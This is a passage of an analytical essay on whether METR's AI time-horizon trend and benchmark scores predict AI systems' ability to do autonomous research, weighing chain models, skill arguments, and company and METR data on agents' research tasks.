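When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, an AI that has completed much of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AIs and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, and Claude Opus 4.5's ratio would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected this model's k to be closer to the human value and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other AIs.

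*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows from METR's curves. If tasks differ in difficulty, a curve can have a ratio below 0.25 whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

If a model's failure rate stays constant during a task, the model is as likely to succeed in both of two separate attempts as it is to complete an equally difficult task of twice the length once. If the failure rate rises during the task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long. In Zhao's median estimates for frontier models, it is about 1.3 times as long on METR's original suite and 1.4 times as long on Time Horizon 1.1.

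This suggests that failure rates rise, the opposite of Hamilton's result, but the evidence is fragile. On the newer suite, none of the ten frontier models shows a clear rise if Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. Zhao's method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even if the estimates are right, the rise may only reflect difficulty growing faster than human time. Researchers would have to test AIs on the same task at several lengths to find out how the failure rate changes within a task.

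A good fit wouldn't prove that a task is a chain of steps, either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same exponential formula to problems that combine mathematics and programming, many of which depend on one correct mathematical insight. The paper presents the constant failure rate only as a simple starting point.

### Small gains in accuracy

The chain model also shows how tiny improvements on short tasks could produce large gains on long ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider an AI that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps H that it completes with success rate s follows from p^H = s:

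H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a 138-step task, and at 99.9%, on a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to have almost stopped while horizons keep growing exponentially.

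This supports the idea of a continuum but makes it harder to use for forecasting, because mistaking 99% per-step accuracy for 99.5% would throw off the estimate of feasible task length by a factor of two.

Sinha and colleagues also found that real models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of this correction in records of failed attempts. A later model was much better at adapting to mistakes than an early version of GPT-4, and less likely to repeat an action that had already failed. An AI that can correct its mistakes doesn't need every step to succeed the first time, so its success rate may fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the chain model predicts.

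The chain model has a more serious problem with research, where nobody may know the steps in advance. Ngo argues that people can almost always break projects longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. One reader replied that in mathematics, finding the right parts is often the main difficulty. A fast but average mathematics student might do a year's worth of an artificial mathematician's work, but probably not 50 years' worth.

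An AI's accuracy at carrying out steps it is given predicts its research ability only if it is also good at working out which steps to take. Choosing the steps is sometimes easy, as when a team repeats a known experiment on ten new materials. But when the result of one experiment changes what the next should be, the AI has to revise the remaining steps as it goes.

### Kokotajlo's finite list of skills

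Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepts that long tasks need extra skills, but thinks there are fewer and fewer of them as tasks get longer. His argument, from a discussion of METR's paper, has four premises:

1. If an AI can do tasks up to a certain length but not longer ones, it lacks some skill that the longer tasks require.
2. People have only a finite number of skills that AIs lack.
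3. Most of these skills already matter in fairly short tasks. Working for ten days instead of one requires fewer new skills than working for an hour instead of six minutes.
4. AIs acquire the missing skills at a constant rate.

If each tenfold increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the last, and an AI gains skills at a steady rate, its horizon should grow faster than exponentially. Suppose tasks of 1 hour require 12 skills that tasks of 6 minutes don't, tasks of 10 hours require 6 more, and tasks of 100 hours another 3. An AI that gains 6 skills a year needs two years for the first tenfold increase in its horizon, one year for the second, and six months for the third. This argument is separate from the claim that AGI would have an infinite horizon.

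Someone responded to the first premise by arguing that skills come in degrees. An AI may go from 50% of human ability to 60% and then 70% without ever lacking the skill altogether. Kokotajlo agreed but didn't think this changed much. He seems right if partial skills also become good enough at a steady rate, although it's less clear what counts as a missing skill when skills can be partial.

The third premise compares the number of skills at each length, but forecasters need to know how long AIs will take to learn them. In the example above, if one of the last three skills is choosing good research questions, and AIs take as long to learn it as the other 20 combined, progress would slow just when it should be fastest according to the argument.

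This objection also applies to the fourth premise. Another participant pointed out that long tasks provide less training data and require the AI to take in more context, so the remaining skills could take longer to learn. Kokotajlo had addressed part of this in his reply to Ngo, two years before METR's paper. He expected that AIs that had mastered tasks of about half an hour would generalise to much longer ones with a little more training, and that AI-assisted research would speed up the rest.

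METR's data don't yet show this thinning out of skills. Nguyen and Fithian found that increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the skills Kokotajlo describes thinned out steadily from the start, the later increase should have been easier. However, time spent reading instructions may explain part of this result, and Kokotajlo's argument depends most on tasks that take days or years, for which METR has little or no data.

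### The general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in very different subjects. This is the best statistical evidence that AIs have some general ability. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

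Principal component analysis summarises such a pattern. It combines the scores into a single weighted total that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds a second total that does the same for the remaining variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first total accounts for about half the variation in the data behind the ECI. Every benchmark has a positive weight in this total, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

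Models that score high on the second total are relatively good at working as agents and relatively bad at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI calls this total "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. The total is only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

Other researchers get different figures for the size of the general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. He compares this with 66% in an earlier study of 591 models, and with the 40% to 60% that psychologists usually find in people. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions a study that found three factors instead of one. The number and size of the factors depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

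Scores can share a large factor even if no single ability explains them all. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to have larger vocabularies because they are older. For AIs, release date and size could play the role of age, and Epoch AI warns that release date and training compute affect its correlations.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the size of AI models directly, using results from a public leaderboard. The usual statistical model produced a dominant factor that seemed to reflect mostly size. When Kearns built size into the analysis, this factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on other benchmarks better than capabilities extracted by an existing method based on principal component analysis.

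The general factor could still help forecasters if increasing model size improves all the abilities, but only while developers make progress by building larger models. They might switch to methods that improve some abilities much more than others.

Krakauer's data contain hints of such a switch. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 on, after reasoning models arrived. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. The older benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, which weakens correlations even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

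Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each one because customers want it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

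Even in the contingent world, developers could keep improving everything they can train and measure, as long as they have enough money and data. Performance on short tasks would then predict an ability only if developers also worked on it. None of the benchmarks in these analyses covers years of original research, so the analyses can't show whether the general factor extends to such research.

### Scholl's objection

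Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, doubts that time is a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, calculating an enormous number of digits and persuading a hostile leader to end a war all take a long time, but for different reasons.

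A related problem is that METR counts only successful human attempts. That works reasonably well for a bug that most programmers could fix given enough time. But Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem after many skilled mathematicians had failed, and most of his colleagues could not have proved it in that time. For such discoveries, the time the successful person took doesn't measure how unlikely success was.

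Scholl's second argument is about which tasks benchmarks include. To write an automatic test, a benchmark designer has to know what a correct solution looks like, and often what partial progress looks like. Scholl thinks such problems tend to be easier because their solutions are closer to existing knowledge, although he accepts that famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions. Developers can also train AI on problems that can be tested automatically. Benchmarks would then overstate AI's general ability, because the tasks that are easy to measure are also easy to train for.

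Scholl concludes that using these tasks to date transformative AI is like using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the first Moon landing. We can know the order of two achievements and still know little about the time between them. Canoes came before spaceships, and an AI that can't use a mouse probably can't improve itself. Scholl accepts that even small gains would be informative if the skills shared a continuum, and that a strange proxy can work without one, but he sees no good reason to assume that the continuum exists or that this proxy works without it.

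One reader compared the horizon trend to scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers use more computing power. Models with lower errors also tend to do better on a very wide range of tasks, although nobody derived this from first principles. Scholl answered that there is more evidence for scaling laws than for the horizon trend, and that it is unclear what scaling laws imply about AI timelines.

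Scholl suggested that a good measure of AI should also describe differences between people, such as what made Isaac Newton so productive. Another reader objected that human thinking depends heavily on working memory, while an AI with a vastly larger working memory might be limited by something else. This is a reasonable answer to Scholl, but it also weakens the case for measuring AI in human hours, because what makes a task slow for people may not make it hard for an AI with different limits.

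A more constructive reply was to measure only tasks where people spend most of their time thinking, which excludes shovelling and routine calculation. Longer tasks of this kind require people to explore more options, learn from the results and keep their plans consistent. This answers the canal example, but researchers would have to separate thinking time from routine work, and METR's human times don't distinguish the two.

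Defenders of *AI 2027* also replied that its forecast doesn't need a scale covering every human achievement, because it relies mainly on machine-learning engineering. They argued that if AIs can do long coding tasks, researchers can run more experiments and find the missing ideas sooner. Critics answered that "long coding tasks" include both routine work and work that needs several original ideas. Running experiments may well be mostly routine, but more experiments help only if someone chooses useful ones and has enough computing power to run them.

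### Learning, new concepts and choosing problems

A reply to Ngo gives a good example of what short tasks may leave out. An engineer spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, and built up a set of concepts specific to the device. When someone suggested a weaker laser, he could within seconds list the consequences and possible ways to deal with them, but only because of the weeks he had spent learning.

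The engineer argued that today's kind of language model could not learn a new field this way, however much text people gave it. He thought an AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person a month, because following a very long plot doesn't require building new concepts from scratch. The two tasks would then take a person the same time but need different abilities.

Ngo replied that the right comparison is the whole month of lidar research, and that only a one-month AGI would have to match it. He also thought a really good summary of a long book would require much of the same conceptual work. His reply keeps his definition consistent but leaves open whether AIs that can do every one-day task are close to doing the month of research.

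Other replies mentioned learning a profession, which can take people several years, and deciding which questions are both promising and manageable. A benchmark usually provides the question. METR's contractors already had relevant experience before they were timed, so the recorded time for a two-hour task leaves out the years they spent becoming programmers.

A defender of the continuum can answer that short tasks require small amounts of these abilities. Someone who debugs an unfamiliar program has to learn how it works, form a hypothesis and decide what to check first. Research may be the same activity on a larger scale. But the critics are right that a high score doesn't show how much of each ability the AI used, because it may have recognised a familiar bug instead of learning anything about the program.

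### A codebase and the laws of electromagnetism

Suppose a company wants to translate a 1,000-module program into a new programming language. A team might need years, but the old program shows what each module should do. If an AI translates each module correctly 90% of the time and one error ruins the project, its chance of success is practically zero. If a reliable test catches every error and the AI gets up to five independent attempts at each module, its chance of completing all 1,000 is about 99%.

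Real projects are harder than this because modules affect one another, tests miss errors, and an AI that fails once at a module often fails again. But checking can turn years of human work into many short tasks that the AI doesn't have to get right the first time. The chain model works best for this kind of project. Such projects also support Scholl's point about units, because total human time is a poor measure of how difficult they are for an AI.

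The discovery of the laws of electromagnetism is very different. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current moves a compass needle. In 1831 Michael Faraday showed that a changing magnetic field produces a current. James Clerk Maxwell published a unified theory in 1865. Many of the experiments took hours or days, and a physics teacher could now arrange them in a sensible order.

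Nobody could have written that list in 1820. Physicists had to decide which effects were worth investigating, and Faraday and Maxwell had to develop the idea of a field that fills the space around magnets and currents. An AI that could carry out every experiment on the teacher's list might still not have come up with the list. It is also unclear how much human time to assign to the task, since many people worked on the problem over 45 years and much of their work led nowhere.

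Short tasks and transformative capabilities may still share one continuum of skill. Faraday also learned from small experiments, and an AI that chooses well among three possible causes of a bug may be developing the ability to choose among research programmes. But success at debugging is only weak evidence of this, because the programmer already has the right concepts and can tell when the bug is gone.

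Most AI research probably lies between these two examples. Making a known training method run faster is closer to porting the codebase, while inventing a different way for AIs to learn may be closer to electromagnetism. The continuum could therefore be good enough to forecast part of AI research but not the rest.

### Predictions that differ

Both sides can explain rising horizons and benchmark scores. They disagree about what researchers would find in more specific tests:

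| Test | One continuum | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Give an AI longer and longer versions of the same project | Success falls smoothly | Success drops sharply once the AI has to form a new concept or choose the next question |
| Compare month-long tasks that have detailed instructions with month-long tasks that require learning something new | AIs master both at about the same time, or with a steady delay | The gap stays large or grows as AIs improve |
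| Train an AI only on checkable tasks | Its judgement in research improves too | Its judgement improves little |
| Test models of the same age on an unusual ability that developers haven't trained | Scores follow general capability | Scores have little to do with general capability |

Under the chain model, if failure rates are constant, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on a task should succeed 64% of the time on one twice as long. If Kokotajlo is right, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the one before, even without extra money or help from AI.

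The training experiment would be the most useful for forecasting autonomous research, because it would improve a model's execution directly and show whether its judgement improves too. Researchers can use METR's new tasks to compare models' judgement, but developers would have to run the experiment itself. They would train two copies of the same model, giving one extra practice on checkable tasks, and have experts who don't know which is which assess the research questions each copy chooses.

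## Evidence on autonomous research

Until 2026, forecasters had very little data on how well AI agents do real research. METR's tasks were mostly self-contained software problems, and AI companies didn't publish detailed records of their own work. In September of that year, OpenAI published AI agents' success rates on the company's internal research tasks, and Google later released a similar chart. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Forecasters can now compare the time horizon trend with how agents perform on research that people wanted done.

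### METR's longer tasks

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At the 207-day doubling time in METR's original paper, they would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

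A horizon of one working week is close to what the earlier trend implied. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. Seven more months at that rate gives 40 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. However, METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the same calculation gives a range of 17 to 222 hours, and any result in that range would have fitted the trend.

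The lengths of the new long tasks are also uncertain because, according to Newsroom America, they are estimates. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a consistent tendency to overestimate very long tasks would not.

### How much the human times matter

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis but allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This uncertainty came from failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people attempted, and tasks whose length was only estimated.

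The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A factor of 2.3 in either direction from a 40-hour horizon gives a range of 17 to 92 hours. That is a big difference to someone deciding which projects to give to an AI. It matters less to a forecaster, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

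ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which might bias the doubling time. If so, those tasks would have taken the other contractors longer than METR recorded, and horizons measured against a fixed standard of skill would have grown faster than the published ones. Witkin suspects the opposite, that long tasks in particular have inflated times. METR could help settle this by releasing data on who did which tasks.

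None of this tests whether the tasks resemble research. A doubling time can measure progress on work unlike research even if errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans barely affect it.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's update also includes judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and it requires deciding what is worth measuring and how to measure it. METR's staff do this professionally, so they are well placed to judge the designs.

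Accounts of the result conflict. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar.

The two statements in Newsroom America are compatible if the bar is minimum competence and METR would only want to use designs that exceed it. Faisal may instead count "borderline" as a failure. On any of these readings, the best models had not yet done this part of a researcher's job well enough to be useful, but they had come much closer in a year.

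In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is relevant to AI research because researchers also have to assess arguments that no experiment will settle soon, such as arguments about whether a line of work is promising.

These results fit the view that judgement is partly a separate skill, because models that complete week-long checkable tasks still fall short here. Defenders of a single skill continuum can point out that judgement also improved. Deciding between the two views requires knowing whether judgement improved as fast as execution, which two verbal grades a year apart can't show. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

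### OpenAI's records of research tasks

OpenAI reports that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate doubled on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

We can convert these four percentages into rough horizons using the type of curve METR uses. In the calculation below, we treat all tasks in a group as having the same typical length, 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other, and draw a curve through the two points for each month.

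| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The slopes support METR's method. OpenAI's agents do worse on longer research tasks, and each doubling of length reduces their success about as much as it does on METR's own tasks. This result was not guaranteed, since length made very little difference to success on the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

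The 50% horizon in the table grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, so it doubled every five months. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly and would take about a year and a half to double at that pace. The rates differ because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which made the curve of success rate against task length shallower. This suggests that agents still fail fairly often on short tasks.

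The 50% figures are more trustworthy than the 80% figures because the October success rates were close to 50%. The 80% figures extend the curve to tasks of a few minutes, far from the two groups of tasks used to draw it. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The following rates come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT:

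| Kind of task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

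Whether a task is checkable or requires judgement does not explain this pattern. Agents did worst at writing code for serving a model, which is easy to test for speed and correctness, but did well at answering questions, which is harder to score automatically. Task length may explain some of the difference. Checking on a training run probably takes less time than rewriting part of a serving system, so a fair comparison would use tasks of the same length.

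A research project usually needs several of these kinds of work. If a project required an agent to build an environment, launch a run and monitor it, and success at each step were independent, the agent would complete all three without help about 8% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). The true figure could be much higher, because real steps aren't independent and an agent can try again. But a person still has to be available to step in when the agent fails, so a high success rate on some tasks doesn't show that an agent can do research autonomously.

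### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI also asked its staff where the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came from. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the key ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, although models helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

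Staff still consider themselves better than the agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher was not at all sure that this advantage would last. According to TechRadar, agents also had trouble planning experiments, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

Statements like these are weak evidence about exact shares of credit. People may overrate their own contribution, and a researcher who reads ten suggestions from an agent may later forget which one started a line of thought. But the statements are consistent with the results of METR's evaluation-design task, which used a different method and different judges. Both suggest that agents contribute more to carrying out research than to deciding what research to do.

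### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' data to argue that horizon forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes for Google's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks or broken tools. Google's figure comes from material released with its Gemini Argon model and covers only one period.

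He compares these with the horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores. METR had not measured all the latest models, so he converts their ECI scores to horizons at the usual five points per doubling. The predicted horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

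Part of the gap depends on the conversion from ECI points, which forecasters can't check at the top of the range. But the gap is also large in a more cautious comparison that uses a measured horizon. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. This compares different companies' models, and those that OpenAI used in October were newer, so their factor may well be higher.

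If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the forecast by five doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicts.

He says little about Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind. Anthropic let METR examine its records, but METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

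### Whose hours, and who judges the result

The simplest explanation for the gap is that OpenAI and Google measure task length differently from METR. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would need. If the companies estimate how long their own specialists would take, they would get a much shorter length for the same task. Naam acknowledges this difference and cites a factor of up to ten, but replies that the gaps are far larger.

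They are, but a factor of ten would still account for most of the delay, leaving gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings each. In METR's small comparison of contractors with the maintainers of its own software, the factor ranged from 5 to 18.

OpenAI's researchers also need work they can use, which is a stricter standard than passing METR's automatic checks. Maintainers often reject code that passes its tests, so stricter judging could plausibly make horizons about four times shorter. If so, the two effects together would amount to a factor of 40, enough to explain the whole gap at OpenAI and nearly all of it at Google.

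If this explanation is right, a model with a 9-hour horizon on METR's scale can be relied on for only a quarter of an hour of a specialist's work. Naam would then be right to reject the popular, literal reading of METR's chart, but wrong to conclude that the chart itself is mistaken.

### Impossible requests

Ambiguous and impossible requests lower the measured 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as written. An agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, because 0.94 × 0.85 is 0.80. With the slope in OpenAI's October data, tasks have to be about an eighth as long for an agent to succeed 94% of the time rather than 80%. The measured 80% horizon would be about an eighth of its true value, while the 50% horizon would be too short by a factor of only 1.7.

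Naam has already tried to correct for such requests, and he says uncertainty about the correction doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The example shows why the size of the correction matters so much. METR can remove broken tasks from its suite before testing a model, but a company that uses its employees' real requests has to guess afterwards which failures were the agent's fault.

### Harder work for better models

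OpenAI warns that its success rates depend on more than model quality, because staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports growth in their use of agents from half a working day per researcher each day to 5.7 working days, counting eight hours of continuous operation as one working day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% at least 16.

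Such a change can hide a lot of progress. In an invented example, agents complete 40% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones in spring, then 70% and 20% by autumn.

| | Unfamiliar share of tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 20% | 34% |
| Autumn, same mix | 20% | 60% |
| Autumn, harder mix | 60% | 40% |

If staff give AI harder work in the autumn, a gain of 26 percentage points can look like a gain of 6. Grouping the tasks by length would not reveal the change in difficulty, because they could all take a person three hours.

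The bias can also run the other way, because researchers learn what agents are good at and may stop giving them tasks that are likely to fail. Success rates would then rise even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI could separate these effects by running every new model on a fixed sample of real tasks, or by giving its October requests to the model it used in March.

Naam's growth comparison also covers only four months, in which METR's trend predicts slightly more than one doubling of horizons. A rise of a few points in the rate of impossible requests, or a moderate change in delegation, could hide a single doubling of the 80% horizon. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between them.

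His claim of slower growth is therefore plausible but not established. The 50% horizons implied by OpenAI's figures support a milder version of it. On METR's trend, the horizon would have grown 3.8-fold between March and October, but OpenAI's figures imply 2.6-fold growth. If both rates continued, the ratio between the two horizons would grow by about half every seven months.

### Tests by outsiders

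The companies choose what to publish about their own models, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is largely AI research. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's own index.

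In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a complete project by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

Critics of the skill continuum would expect this division between execution and judgement, which appears here within a single project. But two papers are a very small sample. An agent that produced acceptable work 70% of the time would still fail on both about 9% of the time. Researchers may also be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently, so it would help to know how often they would accept another human team's work.

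### The expenditure horizon

METR has also tried measuring research in money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement, with the AI the better buy below that budget and the person above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had noticed in earlier tests that agents made quick, cheap gains on simple problems but fell behind people as budgets grew.

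METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a language model as fast as they can. The task is fixed, and contestants may change only the training method. Since May 2024, 82 recorded improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

The calculation has three steps:

1. METR estimated what progress costs people. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.
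2. Six models worked on the problem separately, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on computing and on operating the model.
3. METR compared the gains from each budget and looked for the point where people would have done equally well for the same money.

The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would produce an improvement of about 4%.

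The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

This test has two advantages over time horizons. The expenditure horizon includes time spent on ideas that didn't work, as any measure of research should. The speedrun's contributors said such ideas took up most of their time, but METR leaves failed human attempts out of a task's length. The expenditure horizon also gives credit for partial progress, while a time horizon records only success or failure.

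METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. It may also be too low for a fair comparison, because the agents started from a method that people had already improved 78 times. If the easy gains were gone by then, the next 1% would probably have cost people more than the average of $2,500, and the agents' horizons would be longer than METR's estimates. The contest also supplies a clear goal and an easy way to measure progress. Agents that struggle to find original ideas here would probably struggle more if they also had to choose the goal.

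### Mathematics as evidence on the other side

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unpublished model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

If even a modest share of the manuscripts are correct and new, they are the strongest evidence so far that AI can do original research. They also weaken the claim that AI only repeats known combinations of steps, since a new proof often requires finding the right intermediate results.

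A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is interesting, whether anyone had proved it before, and whether the formal statement matches the informal problem. For hundreds of manuscripts, this will take them a long time. Forecasters also can't tell from the number of manuscripts how many attempts failed or how much people helped choose the problems.

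Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because its answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to verify. AI could therefore succeed in mathematics while progressing slowly in sciences where experiments take months. Critics should still be careful about saying that models good at short, checkable tasks can't do research, because they may already be doing it in at least one field.

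### How the horizon does as a predictor of research

The time horizon passes some of the tests of a useful proxy. Longer research tasks are harder for OpenAI's agents, by about the expected amount, and the agents improved substantially while horizons on METR's tasks were rising. Their improvement was somewhat slower than METR's trend at the 50% success level. It seems to have been much slower at the 80% level, but the data there are too fragile to support a firm conclusion.

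Its link to real work also looks similar at two companies, since Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 are closer than there was reason to expect. This evidence is limited because both numbers rely on the same ECI conversion and Google's data cover only one period.

METR's time horizon does not directly predict how long a research task AI can handle. Anyone who read METR's hours as a specialist's hours would have been wrong by a factor of 15 or more. Forecasters could correct for this if the factor were constant, but the OpenAI data suggest that it may be growing.

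There is also no good evidence that the horizon predicts research ability better than a model's release date does. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on the speedrun than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as their capabilities would suggest, but they are also newer. OpenAI's success rates rose over the year, but its models also improved in other ways during that time. OpenAI could test this fairly cheaply by running models of similar age but very different horizons on the same real research tasks.

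The remaining tests are whether the proxy holds up when developers train for it, and when models move beyond the range in which it has been checked. Agents are weak at designing evaluations and producing original ideas, which is a warning on both counts, because developers have trained hardest on work that is easy to check and long research projects depend heavily on work that is hard to check. The warning is less serious because agents' judgement seems to be improving, as METR's grades for evaluation design rose within a year.

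## Evidence on self-improvement

AI could take over most of the research tasks at an AI company without making the company's models improve much faster. Some tasks still need people, experiments need computing power, and new ideas get harder to find, all of which can hold back progress even when agents do well on individual tasks.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

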